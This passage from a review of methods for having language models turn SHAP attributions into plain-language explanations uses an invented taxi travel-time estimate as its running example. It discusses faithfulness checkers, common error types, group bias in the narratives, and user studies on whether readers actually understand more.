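| Base value, with its meaning | 14 minutes, the average over past trips |
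| Ranked contributions | Distance +3½, time and weekday +2, drop-off +2, everything else −½ |
| Input values, with typical values | 5.3 km (average 3.2); 8 am on a weekday; near the main station |
| Feature descriptions | "Drop-off" is the area where the trip ends |
| Units | Minutes added to or subtracted from the estimate |
| Audience | A passenger with no knowledge of statistics |
| Length and limits | At most 50 words; no reasons from outside this list |

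The prompt should explain what the base value means, because the language model could turn a bare "14 minutes" into "longer than your usual ride", which is a different comparison. Including typical values lets the model describe a distance as long without guessing. A program should group, rank and round the contributions beforehand, as it would for a template, so that the language model only has to copy the numbers.

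Published prompts follow this pattern with different limits. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) give the language model a table of each input's contribution, value, average and description, and ask for at most ten sentences about the four largest contributions. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singaporean bank OCBC that explains why a model suspects a customer of moving stolen money. Its prompt contains ten contributions, forbids speculation and requires the language model to name the inputs behind each warning sign. A taxi company could copy that requirement, since a program can look up a named input much more easily than it can interpret a sentence.

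The bank runs its language models on its own hardware so that customer data never leave the institution. A taxi company that uses an outside provider can protect passengers by sending only the details the language model needs, such as "near the main station", and leaving out the passenger's name and the exact address.

### Explingo, a writer and a grader

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) is an early system of this kind, built with GPT-4o, then a leading language model. Its Narrator turns SHAP values into text, and its Grader scores that text. The Narrator receives a short instruction, a line of context such as what the model being explained predicts, and the largest contributions, each with the input's name and value.

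Users can add a few example texts to show the style they want. The researchers wrote examples for nine sets of explanations, drawn from public data on house prices, pupils' results, poisonous mushrooms and malware in PDF files. Some of their house-price examples give dollar amounts, while others say only that a house is cheaper because it has less living space. They also had a program generate more examples and keep those that the Grader scored at or near the maximum.

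The Grader uses four measures:

| Measure | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Everything in the text agrees with the SHAP values, even if the text omits some of them |
| Completeness | The text includes every input with its value and direction |
| Fluency | The style resembles that of the example texts |
| Conciseness | The text has few words for the number of inputs |

Another prompt to GPT-4o scores the first three, and a formula computes conciseness. If $L$ is the number of words, $F$ the number of inputs and $L_{max}$ the longest acceptable number of words per input, a text gets 4 points up to $F L_{max}$ words and none from twice that length. In between, the score is

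$$4\left(2 - \frac{L}{F L_{max}}\right)$$

With three reasons and 12 words for each, a text of up to 36 words would score 4, and one of 45 words would score 3. The other measures also have a maximum of 4 after weighting, so a perfect text scores 16. The averages depended strongly on the examples in the prompt:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
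| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.32 |
| 1 handwritten | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 | 14.17 |
| 5 handwritten | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.71 |
| 1 handwritten, 3 generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 15.03 |
| 5 handwritten, 5 generated | 3.38 | 3.42 | 3.91 | 3.98 | 14.69 |

Accuracy is a yes-or-no judgement, so 4.00 means that every text passed and 3.29 that about 82% did. The examples made the texts shorter and closer to the desired style, but fewer texts passed the accuracy check. The total score obscures this loss of accuracy because it ranks a system that sometimes makes false statements above one that makes none. For travel times, a company should show a text only if it is accurate, and compare styles only among accurate texts.

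The Grader caused some of the failures. It rejected a correct text about a mushroom, and it could not judge phrases such as "the larger file size" because its prompt contained no typical sizes. The researchers had adjusted the Grader's instructions until it agreed with human labels on 96% of 50 test texts. Agreement is probably lower on new texts, because they measured it on the same 50 they had used to adjust the instructions. Even among those 50, the Grader passed one of the 16 inaccurate texts.

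The scores for the individual sets also don't match the averages in the table. For the two best settings, the accuracy scores average 3.2 across all nine sets, including a zero for one malware set, but the table's average for each setting is 3.8. The higher average probably leaves out some of the hardest sets, so part of the apparent gain from generated examples may come from the choice of sets.

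A much smaller model, Mistral 7B, matched the style of the examples almost perfectly but scored below 1 out of 4 for accuracy, so a text can sound right and still misstate most of what it should explain. Zytek and colleagues suggest hiding texts with low scores and showing the usual chart instead, and a taxi app could fall back on its template. XAIstories, another system that turns SHAP values into narratives, was tested on readers, but Zytek and colleagues did not test their texts this way.

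### Five kinds of error

"Inaccurate" covers several different mistakes. On the invented trip, they could look like this:

| Error | Example | What the vector contains |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | "The cold weather adds a little time." | Temperature subtracts 5 seconds |
| Wrong rank | "The main reason is the rush hour." | Distance contributes most |
| Wrong value | "The drop-off area adds 5 minutes." | The drop-off adds 110 seconds |
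| Omission | A text about the distance and the drop-off only | Time and weekday add 120 seconds |
| Invented reason | "Roadworks near the station are slowing traffic." | No input for roadworks |

The wrong sign is hard to notice because people expect cold weather to slow traffic. Leaving something out is an error only if the text seems complete. A passenger doesn't need to read about the five seconds for temperature, but omitting two of the seven extra minutes makes the other reasons look more important than they are.

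A "wrong value" can be a wrong contribution, as in the table, or a wrong input, such as a departure at 9 am. Many published checks cover only the input. But at the bank, misstated contributions were among the most common errors, and some were ten times too large, which for a passenger would turn two minutes into twenty.

### Comparing each claim with the vector

He and Martens check narratives in two steps, adapting a method from earlier work. A language model first lists the inputs that a narrative mentions, with the rank, direction and value given for each. Ordinary code then compares this list with the SHAP table. Listing what a narrative contains is easier for a language model than judging whether the narrative is good, and anyone can inspect the list.

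A taxi company would have to add the size of each contribution. Suppose the language model writes:

> Your ride should take 21 minutes, mainly because of rush hour, which adds 4 minutes. The drop-off near the main station adds 2 minutes because of roadworks, and cold weather adds a little more.

The checker would produce this list:

| Input | Claimed direction and size | Vector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
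| Time and weekday | Adds 4 minutes, main reason | +120 seconds, second | Direction right, size and rank wrong |
| Drop-off | Adds 2 minutes | +110 seconds | Correct after rounding |
| Temperature | Adds, no size given | −5 seconds | Wrong direction |
| Distance | Not mentioned | +210 seconds | Omission |
| Roadworks | Given as a reason | No such input | Invented reason |

The checker should allow some tolerance. If the text rounds to the nearest half-minute, a claimed size can be up to 15 seconds off and still be correct. A strict ranking would also reject a text that puts the drop-off before the time and weekday, even though their effects are about equal. The checker should test the order only where the difference is large enough to matter.

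After this check, the program can return the list of errors to the language model for revision. He and Martens tested such a loop on 100 cases from five public datasets, including ones on exam results, bank credit and strokes. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the first version of every text in four runs, and the researchers kept the worst run to leave room for improvement.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 both wrote and checked the texts, the number it marked as unfaithful fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. Most of the original errors concerned rank. Before revision, 90.5% of the ranks across all inputs were correct, compared with 95.8% of the directions and 99% of the values. After two revisions, at least 99% of each were correct.

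The researchers also tried telling the writer exactly how to fix each error. With these instructions, DeepSeek-V3.2 ended with 5 unfaithful texts instead of 14, but Claude ended with 9 instead of 3. In one failure, the writer was told to reorder the sentences and change nothing else. The resulting text listed four inputs in the correct order but still introduced the least important with "most critically".

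Adding a style reviewer gave worse results. When a further prompt asked Claude to suggest smoother transitions and a more logical structure, 25 to 28 of the 100 texts ended up unfaithful. The reviewer proposed changes such as grouping all the favourable reasons together, which read better but changed the ranking. A company that wants to polish the style should run the faithfulness check afterwards.

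When each text could go through up to ten versions, most models stopped improving after the third. Most of the remaining errors were false alarms. The checker had misread texts that used near-synonyms such as "slightly" and "minor", which leave the ranking unclear. Taking the majority reading of five models reduced Claude's remaining errors from 3 to 1 but worsened some of DeepSeek's results, because weaker models could outvote it. Replacing "slightly" with "2 minutes" would avoid much of the problem.

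Shorter texts were also easier to get right. When the first versions covered eight inputs instead of four, Claude found only 75% of the ranks correct initially and 94% after two revisions. This also supports giving passengers no more than three reasons.

These results depend on the checker, which both triggered the corrections and measured success. The researchers read the texts it still flagged, but not all the ones it passed. They relied on an earlier validation in which a similar checker missed no errors. The checker also accepts a text that gives no value for an input, and it never compares the sizes of the contributions. A company should therefore have people read a sample of the texts that pass.

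### When the numbers contradict common sense

Many errors are systematic. In one of the exam cases, the absence of family support raised a pupil's predicted chance of success, but the language model wrote that it lowered the chance. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, call such statements "plausible falsehoods" and measure how often they occur.

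In this study, published in November 2026, five language models wrote explanations of 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admission. The decisions came from models that the researchers had trained on public data. Each prompt contained the person's profile and the three largest contributions, and each explanation could be up to 250 words long. The table shows how often the explanations gave the input values, the directions of the contributions and their ranks correctly.

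| Language model | Values | Directions | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of the direction errors, the text presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the rejection. The two small models made this error with more than half of the favourable inputs, and Claude with 3%. When none of the three largest contributions supported the decision, some models fabricated a reason, such as past difficulties in the records of pupils who had never failed a class.

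A taxi app would face the same problem whenever a contribution goes against expectations. For a Sunday trip at 8 am, the time and weekday may lower the estimate, but a language model could still write that the morning rush adds two minutes. Tests should include many such trips, because a sample of ordinary weekday rides would make the language model look more reliable than it is.

Plausible falsehoods can also affect some groups more than others. In the promotion data, one to five years of experience counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. It made this mistake for both women and men, but more women had that much experience. The text was therefore right about whether the most important input helped or hurt their chances for 37% of the women and 70% of the men. Among taxi passengers, the affected group might be night-shift workers,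 who ride home when most people expect heavy traffic.

Van den Bulck and colleagues generated each explanation with the person's true label, such as race or sex, without it and with a different one, to separate the label's effect from that of the person's data. The prediction models had never used these labels. Even so, 38% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations for non-white law school applicants, and 12% of those for white applicants, included a statement that race and gender had played no role. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the share fell to 10%. The statement is true, but it takes up space. Texts for non-white applicants mentioned about 15% of the inputs outside the top three when the prompt included the labels, compared with 28% when it didn't.

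Removing the labels mostly solved this problem, but the plausible falsehoods remained. Only the two most accurate models, with the labels withheld, showed no significant difference between groups, and a larger sample might still reveal small differences. A taxi company can run a similar test by changing the passenger's name or home district in the prompt while keeping the attribution vector fixed. If the explanations change systematically, the language model is responding to something that played no part in the estimate. Leaving such details out of the prompt is simpler, and explanations written from a template don't vary with them.

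### What a high score can hide

Language models often grade these texts because human readers are slow and expensive. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 to score 660 explanations of forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. The study varied the forecasting model, the attribution method, the language model that wrote the text and the style of prompt. The two grading models scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance to laypeople, relevance to experts and helpfulness.

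The choice of language model affected the scores most. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.66, GPT-4o 4.29 and the small Llama-3-8B 3.90. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two graders and may have scored its own texts too highly, although averaging the two graders' scores limits this effect.

The attribution method made little difference to the average score. Texts with SHAP values and texts with LIME weights both averaged 4.28, and texts without attributions averaged 4.24. Only the score for relevance to experts improved significantly. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that attributions add modest value, but the result also shows a weakness in this kind of grading. A language model without attributions has no information about how much each input contributed, so its reasons are guesses, yet the graders gave them almost the same marks. The graders judged accuracy by comparing each text with the information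 its writer had received, and for these texts that information included no contributions to check the guesses against.

The more elaborate prompts also brought little or no improvement. A plain request averaged 4.35. Asking for several drafts and merging them raised the average to 4.44, but took about seven times as much text and nearly ten times as long. Asking the language model to reason step by step gave 4.17 without examples and 4.01 with them, and the paper concludes that such prompts hurt. But the study used them only with GPT-4o and Llama, whose average over all prompts was about 4.10, so their lower scores partly reflect the absence of DeepSeek-R1. The study covers only three weeks in one household, and its rankings may not hold for other predictions.

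Measures of coverage and stability are more concrete, but they also need careful reading. In *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5, a medium-sized open model, explained predictions of whether heart-failure patients in intensive care would die in hospital. Over 30 runs, the texts mentioned inputs that accounted for 94% of the total size of the main contributions. The score was 72% on a stricter measure that requires the name, value and direction of each input together. For the invented trip, a text could cover 96% of the total by mentioning the distance, the time and the drop-off, yet give the wrong direction for all three.

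The study reports a stability of 1.00 for the texts and 0.97 for the SHAP values. The researchers kept the inputs fixed when they regenerated the texts and resampled the SHAP values. The measure for texts counts only which inputs they mention, not what they state about them. A score of 1.00 therefore means that the language model picked the same inputs each time, not that the text is steadier than the SHAP values behind it. If another background sample changed the taxi model's attributions, the text should change as well.

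Another language model rated the narratives on faithfulness, plausibility, usefulness and help in making sense of the prediction. They averaged 0.81, compared with 0.56 for a plain list of the SHAP values. But the narratives also drew on doctors' notes and medical reference values, so the gain can't come from the wording alone.

### Background reasons and a list of permitted facts

A checker can confirm that the drop-off adds about two minutes, but not why. If a narrative continues "because commuters arrive at the station at this hour", the checker cannot use the attribution vector to confirm or refute that reason. The reason may well be true, and the landmark tests may support it, but that evidence comes from other trips and other data.

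A checker can reject the roadworks as a reason because they are not on the list of inputs. To check the mention of commuters, it needs something other than that list to compare the sentence with.

Zytek and colleagues hope that later systems will give more such reasons, for example that an old house costs more because it was built with better materials. Readers would probably like this, but a language model can produce an equally convincing reason for the opposite effect, for example that an old house costs less because it is expensive to repair. The fluency of a reason is therefore not evidence that it is true.

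A list of permitted facts limits the choice to statements that someone has checked. For the taxi app, it could begin like this:

| Permitted fact | When the text may use it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "The station is busiest in the weekday rush hours." | The drop-off is near the station, adds at least 30 seconds and falls in those hours | The railway's passenger counts and the landmark tests |
| "Trips at this hour usually take longer." | The time and weekday add at least 30 seconds | The company's trip records |
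| "The estimate does not include live traffic or road closures." | Always | The taxi model's list of inputs |

The conditions for showing a fact matter as much as the fact itself. A true sentence about commuters would be misleading next to a drop-off that lowers the estimate. Readers also take any fact next to a number as its cause, so the list should include only facts that the company has some evidence are connected to the number.

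Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a list like this, which gives typical thresholds, the direction of the effect and a short interpretation from published research for each of their 18 medical inputs. *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* (2026) proposes another source for explanations of financial and freight-price forecasts, the factors that human analysts cited in their earlier explanations. That would work for taxis too, if experienced dispatchers wrote down why certain areas are slow and someone checked their reasons against the trip records.

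Putting the list in the prompt is not enough, because the language model in the hospital study added outside information despite strict instructions. A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, sometimes wrote that a patient was receiving dobutamine or dopamine when the data showed that the patient was not. He and Martens's checker already extracts the reason given for each input, so a program could compare that reason with the list. But judging whether two sentences mean the same thing would again require a language model. It is safer to have the language model choose a fact by its number and have the program insert the approved wording.

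### A language model or a template

The table compares the two approaches for a short travel-time explanation. The figures for language models come from different tasks, so they show only the general range.

| | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Exact, unless a rule is wrong | 71 to 99% of directions right before correction, depending on the model |
| Fluency | Correct but repetitive; every language needs its own rules | Natural and easy to adapt to a reader |
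| Cost | Almost nothing per text, but people have to write the rules | 0.38 cents per text in Explingo, including grading |
| Delay | Too short to notice | 6 to 40 seconds per text at the bank |
| Unplanned cases | Need a new pattern | Usually possible without new rules |

At 0.38 cents each, explanations for a million rides a day would cost a company about $3,800 daily, and many passengers would never read them. That price dates from 2024, and similar quality probably costs less now. The delay is a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues tested three open models on one powerful graphics processor. The fastest, GPT-OSS-120B, took 5.7 seconds per alert and also scored highest for factual accuracy, at 4.2 out of 5. Gemma 3 27B took 40 seconds and scored 2.6. These texts were longer than a passenger's explanation would be, but writing, checking and revising a text requires at least three calls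 to a language model, which takes too long for a passenger waiting at the kerb, though not for a bank analyst.

Most of the language models in these studies are older than the best ones of late 2026. *Explingo* used GPT-4o, and the electricity study added Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1. He and Martens tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Mistral Medium 3.1 and Llama 3.3. The most recent model used to write statements, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also got the most directions and ranks right in the November study. Newer models are likely to make fewer mistakes, so a company that uses the best model available would probably see lower error rates than these. The rates are still relevant to a company that chooses a small model for its price or speed, or so that it can run the model on its own computers.

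The company can combine the two approaches for the standard explanation. The rules for the invented trip allow fewer than 400 different texts. A language model could write all of them in advance, with gaps for the numbers and landmarks. A checker and a person could then review each one. At Explingo's price, the writing and grading would cost about $1.50 per language. The app would fill the gaps as with any template, so passengers would get natural sentences without a delay or a new risk of error.

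A live language model is more useful for follow-up questions, which nobody can list in advance. But the attribution vector doesn't contain every answer. If the passenger asks how much time leaving at 3 am would save, the program has to run the taxi model again with the new departure time and put the result into the prompt.

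## Studies of whether readers understand more

A passenger can misunderstand the estimate even when the text matches the attribution vector in every detail, and only tests with readers can reveal this. Many studies have asked readers to rate how clear such texts are. Fewer have tested understanding with questions that have right and wrong answers, and their results are less favourable to text than the ratings are.

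### Four ways to measure understanding

Researchers use ratings, comprehension questions, summaries and tests of simulatability, which is how well a reader can predict the model's output, or its change when an input changes. For the invented trip, the questions could be:

| Measure | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | "How easy was this explanation to understand, from 1 to 5?" | None, since it asks for an opinion |
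| Comprehension question | "Which added more to the estimate, the distance or the drop-off area?" | The distance |
| Summary | "In one sentence, why is the estimate above the average?" | Mainly the distance, then the time and day and the drop-off area about equally |
| Simulatability | "Would the estimate fall if you left at 3 am?" | Yes |

Most passengers could answer the 3 am question without any explanation, because they know that the streets are empty at night. If they were asked how far the estimate would fall, the correct answer would be five minutes, but the passenger's text doesn't contain that figure. A careful reader may say "two" because that is the figure for the time and day. A fair version of the question would include the option "the explanation doesn't tell me" and count it as correct.

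Researchers can separate the explanation's effect from general knowledge by giving the same questions to people who see only the trip and the estimate. They can also choose cases that go against expectations, such as the Sunday trip at 8 am, where a reader who assumes a morning rush will be wrong about whether the time raises or lowers the estimate.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, invented a task in which general knowledge was no help. Their 200 participants saw artificial curves with highlighted stretches and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each curve in class A or class B. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, they made 20 predictions without it. The highlighting overlapped with the stretch that determined the class by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

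Participants predicted less accurately when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was fully correct, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. Some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, so the same reader can do well on a simulatability test and poorly on a summary. Participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. If this also holds for text, passengers' ratings would be a poor way to detect errors in an explanation.

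In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, people's ratings of how well they understood charts of a loan model were also only a rough guide to their scores on questions about the model. The correlation was 0.33, so ratings accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in scores.

### Ratings of clarity

Readers usually say they understand a chart better when it comes with a text. In the largest recent study, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), 128 people saw seven charts with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. The charts included SHAP and LIME plots and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. With the text, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. It rose for all seven charts, by 0.19 to 0.53 points.

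This result covers only perceived clarity, since nobody had to answer a question about the models. The texts also contained information that the charts lacked. The circuit board text explains what yellow and blue mean, suggests which parts to inspect and adds that such heatmaps raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. A short colour key might have produced part of the gain, and the accuracy figures may have reassured people without improving their understanding.

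Participants spent only about 5% longer on the pages with text, a difference that could be due to chance. Either the text saved them time on the chart or many skimmed the text. They were also unusual, as 59% said they used tools for explaining AI at least once a week. The text helped less frequent users of such tools more, so passengers might gain more than this sample did.

*ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) separated the effect of adding any text to a SHAP chart from the effect of including background information in that text. Five laypeople and two doctors rated charts for a model that predicts liver disease. They rated the charts alone, with a generic text from ChatGPT, and with a text whose prompt also described the blood tests and the model's purpose.

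| Average rating out of 5 | Chart | Chart and generic text | Chart and text with background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Doctors | 3.25 | 3.90 | 4.20 |

The averages for the texts include a question about combining text and visuals, which didn't apply to the chart on its own. Without that question, the laypeople's averages are 1.55, 2.50 and 3.20, so the order stays the same. But even the best text scored only slightly above the middle of the scale, and five people are too few to show how laypeople in general would respond.

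The improvement may come from the definitions in the text with background. A layperson can't do much with a bar labelled "AST", and the text explains that AST is an enzyme found in the liver and muscles. Plainer labels could have put some of that information on the chart itself. In interviews, participants also valued getting the explanation in their native language, while the doctors wanted it to be concise.

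Users also rated text favourably in two other small studies. In *A Mobile Application Front-End for Presenting Explainable AI Results* (2026), 12 users of an app that estimates diabetes risk gave the text 4.50 out of 5 for clarity, and the bar chart and pie chart 3.75 each. The paper calls its overall score of 4.31 "user comprehension", although the score comes from ratings. Participants with little schooling found both charts hard at first and relied on the text. The pie chart is also a weak alternative to compare with text, because its slices can't show negative contributions.

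In *CHiRPE* (2026), clinicians rated symptom charts combined with short narratives as the most interpretable. The standard SHAP charts in the comparison showed the contributions of single words, so grouping words into symptoms may have helped as much as adding the narratives did.

The fatty-liver study is less encouraging. In *On the role of explanations in machine learning prediction of nonalcoholic steatohepatitis*, Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues (2025) showed medical practitioners a model's prediction for a patient, followed by a SHAP chart and a text listing the factors that raised or lowered the risk. For a decision tree, the text also gave the thresholds that led to the prediction, but for a random forest, which combines many trees, it listed only the factors and their values. Eleven practitioners remained after the researchers removed four people who had clicked through quickly with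 uniform answers.

The practitioners rated the two kinds of explanation about equally. They tended to agree that the explanations were easy to understand, but their ratings were closer to neutral on whether the explanations made medical sense or helped them judge the prediction. One asked why albumin was listed first and LDL cholesterol third. SHAP had ranked the factors by their effect on the model, which can differ from their medical importance.

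This study can't show whether the text helped, because every explanation included both a chart and text. The researchers also used only correct predictions, although the random forest was right in about 75% of cases and the decision tree in 68%. They state in their summary that explanations slightly increase usability and trustworthiness, but concede in the discussion that the ratings don't settle whether this is true.

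### A text against a table of numbers

An early experiment shows that a text can help readers with one question and hinder them with another. In *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning* (2018), Forrest, Sripada and colleagues used LIME to explain why a neural network had refused someone credit. Sixteen people saw LIME's weights in a table and 23 saw a template text that covered the same nine inputs, then everyone answered the same questions.

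| Question | Table | Text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you understand the decision? (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 4.35 | 0.043 |
| Which input mattered most? | 81% correct | 91% correct | 0.622 |
| Which inputs favoured giving credit? | 90% correct | 64% correct | below 0.0001 |
| Which inputs favoured refusing it? | 93% correct | 83% correct | 0.113 |
| Was the decision close? (1 is the right answer) | 2.00 | 1.30 | 0.037 |

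The group with the text felt they understood more but were worse at picking out the inputs in the applicant's favour. In the table, a reader only has to look for numbers without a minus sign. The text lists the four favourable inputs in its last sentence, after all the unfavourable ones. One of the four is a history of delayed payments, which many people would expect to count against an applicant.

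The text did better on whether the decision was close because it almost states the answer, giving 81% of the total influence as towards refusing credit and 19% as towards giving it. Readers of the table could have worked out these percentages from the same weights, but only by adding up nine numbers. Putting the two totals under the table would have made the comparison fairer. The table also showed most of its weights to 16 or more decimal places, as in −0.4091315961509456, which would make it harder to read than almost any text.

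The result for the favourable inputs is less certain than its very small p-value suggests. With 39 people, a p-value that small is possible only if the test treated each person's answer about each input as a separate observation. The experiment also covered only one decision, and 35 of the participants had a university degree. Forrest and colleagues regarded the experiment as preliminary and thought that the text should have left out the minor inputs.

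For the invented trip, this result supports showing "minus ½ for everything else" separately from the reasons that add time, because a passenger reading quickly could otherwise mistake it for another delay.

### Predicting the model's answer

In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023) measured simulatability by asking ten people with a background in computational linguistics to guess what a language model had predicted. The model had classified film reviews as positive or negative and news articles by topic, and an attribution method had scored each word. The participants read these texts with different kinds of explanation before guessing.

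The heatmap coloured the words by their scores. To make the template text, a program searched for the most important words and phrases and put them into fixed sentences. GPT-3.5 wrote another text from the scores. For the film reviews, some explanations consisted only of extracted words.

| Explanation | Reviews: correct guesses | Reviews: ease (1 to 7) | News: correct guesses | News: ease (1 to 7) |
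|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 90.8% | 4.35 | 79.8% | 5.02 |
| Extracted words | 85.9% | 4.00 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Template text | 87.5% | 4.67 | 79.5% | 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5 text | 94.1% | 5.88 | 77.6% | 5.77 |

Participants found the GPT-3.5 texts easiest to understand for both the reviews and the news articles. For the news articles, however, they guessed slightly less accurately with those texts than with the heatmap. They guessed no better with the template text than with the heatmap for either type of material, although they found the template text a little easier to understand for the reviews.

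General knowledge explains much of the high accuracy, because participants could read an enthusiastic review and guess that a model that is usually right would call it positive. The reviews that the model got wrong are therefore more informative. On these, participants' accuracy fell to 74.5% with the heatmap, 63.9% with the template text and 58.4% with the extracted words, but was still 84.7% with the GPT-3.5 text. Random guessing would give 50%.

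Readers of the GPT-3.5 texts may have done better because the texts contained clues to the model's prediction. GPT-3.5 had access to that prediction, and although Feldhus and colleagues deleted the predicted label and close synonyms from its texts, other clues could remain. The texts expressed doubt about the prediction for 55% of the reviews that the model had misjudged. Reviews had only two possible answers, so a reader who noticed this doubt could choose the less obvious one. News articles had four possible topics, and the texts expressed doubt for only 23% of those the model had misjudged. For the news articles, readers of the GPT-3.5 texts guessed correctly 64.5% of the time, against 70.2% with the heatmap.

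The GPT-3.5 texts also contained errors that the ratings don't reflect. One changed a reviewer's "good premise" to "bad premise". The template texts always matched the scores, but participants found them less helpful.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that template texts that cited whole sentences as evidence made a model's answers to questions easier to predict than texts that listed single words, which can be uninformative on their own.

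### XAIstories

The best-known result in favour of narratives comes from the XAIstories study, *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to turn SHAP values into stories of up to eight sentences. The 66 laypeople surveyed on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk found the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases.

These respondents saw the story and a list of the person's or team's data, but no SHAP values, so they could not check whether the story reported the contributions correctly. A convincing story can still be wrong, as in the paper's own sample about a refused loan, where the applicant lives in "their own house" although the data beside it show that the applicant rents.

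Thirty-six data scientists who also saw the SHAP values found the stories convincing in 77.8% of cases. Only 38.9% of them felt the stories made them more confident in their understanding, although 91.7% expected the stories to do this for a general audience. Five said the stories contained assumptions that might not be correct, and six thought the stories added little to the chart.

Martens and colleagues tested comprehension separately. Sixty-eight people took the role of bank employees and answered four types of question, once with a story and once with a SHAP chart.

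| Task | Correct with story | Correct with chart | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% | below 0.001 |
| Work out how changes to two inputs would affect the decision | 64.7% | 48.5% | 0.029 |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% | 0.237 |
| Decide on the credit, with the model's decision counted as correct | 44.1% | 44.1% | 0.500 |

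The difference of 50 percentage points on the summary task is the strongest evidence that a text can help laypeople, but this task is also the one that most resembles the story. The prompt told GPT-4 to end the story with a summary, so readers could look for the option closest to the last lines, while those with a chart had to work out a summary themselves. Passengers who want only the main reason would benefit from this help, but the result doesn't show that they could use the explanation for anything else.

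Each of the eight questions was about a different loan applicant, so some of the difference could come from the applicants or the answer options. The difference is probably too large for these to explain all of it.

The question about changing two inputs seems to require deeper understanding, but SHAP values don't generally show what would happen if inputs changed. The model was also a random forest, in which the effect of one input can depend on another. The statistical evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.029 suggests, because that value comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for an advantage of the story. A two-sided test would give about 0.057, above the usual limit of 0.05. Both tests treat the two sets of answers as if they came from different people.

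General knowledge could have helped with every question, since most people expect an overdrawn account to count against a loan. Readers can use such knowledge with either format, but a story in everyday language may make it easier to apply. The study had no group without an explanation, so its results can't separate what readers learned about the model from what they already believed about loans.

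In the same survey, 72.1% of respondents preferred the stories for speed, yet they took 10.6% longer to answer with a story than with a chart. The time difference wasn't statistically significant, but there was no sign that the stories were faster.

### A fair chart

In the XAIstories test, people who read the SHAP charts had a harder task than those who read the stories. The loan data had 20 inputs, and GPT-4 was instructed to mention only the most important ones in its stories. A chart limited to the same few inputs, with a sentence on how to read it, would have been a better comparison.

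Laypeople can learn to read such charts. In *Your Model Is Unfair*, 438 mostly inexperienced people went through a tutorial about a model that predicts whether to wear a coat. They then saw seven loan scenarios with one of six kinds of explanation. The loan model had only five inputs, and participants had to state whether it would approve the loan, which input mattered most and which inputs pushed towards each answer.

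| Explanation | Average comprehension score |
|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 |
| SHAP waterfall chart, with one bar per input | 39.7 |
| SHAP force chart, with all contributions in one bar | 38.7 |
| ELI5, a coloured table of contributions | 36.3 |
| Ceteris-paribus charts, which plot the output as one input changes | 23.9 |
| Anchors, mainly text | 23.0 |

Anchors, the mostly textual explanation, came last, but this doesn't mean text is worse than charts, because Anchors left out information that readers needed for two of the questions. It gives a rule, such as a range of values within which the model nearly always makes the same decision, and doesn't state how much each input contributed. Readers of the ceteris-paribus charts had a similar problem, because they had to infer each input's importance from the shape of a line. The explanations that showed contributions explicitly averaged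 39.0, and the other two averaged 23.5.

Including the numbers may therefore matter more than choosing between a chart and a sentence. For the invented trip, a chart that allowed a fair comparison with the passenger's text would start at 14 minutes, end at 21 and have four labelled bars: +3½ minutes for distance, +2 for time and day, +2 for the drop-off area and −½ for everything else. Comparing the text with a plot of eight raw inputs, including latitude, would test the grouping and naming of the inputs as well as the wording.

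### Keeping the facts the same

*From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test the effect of wording while keeping the content the same. The study is about causal graphs, in which arrows show what influences what, so its results don't transfer directly to attribution vectors. A program stored every relation and number in one list and used it to produce both a direct text and a story with fictional characters. The two texts differed in length by less than 10%.

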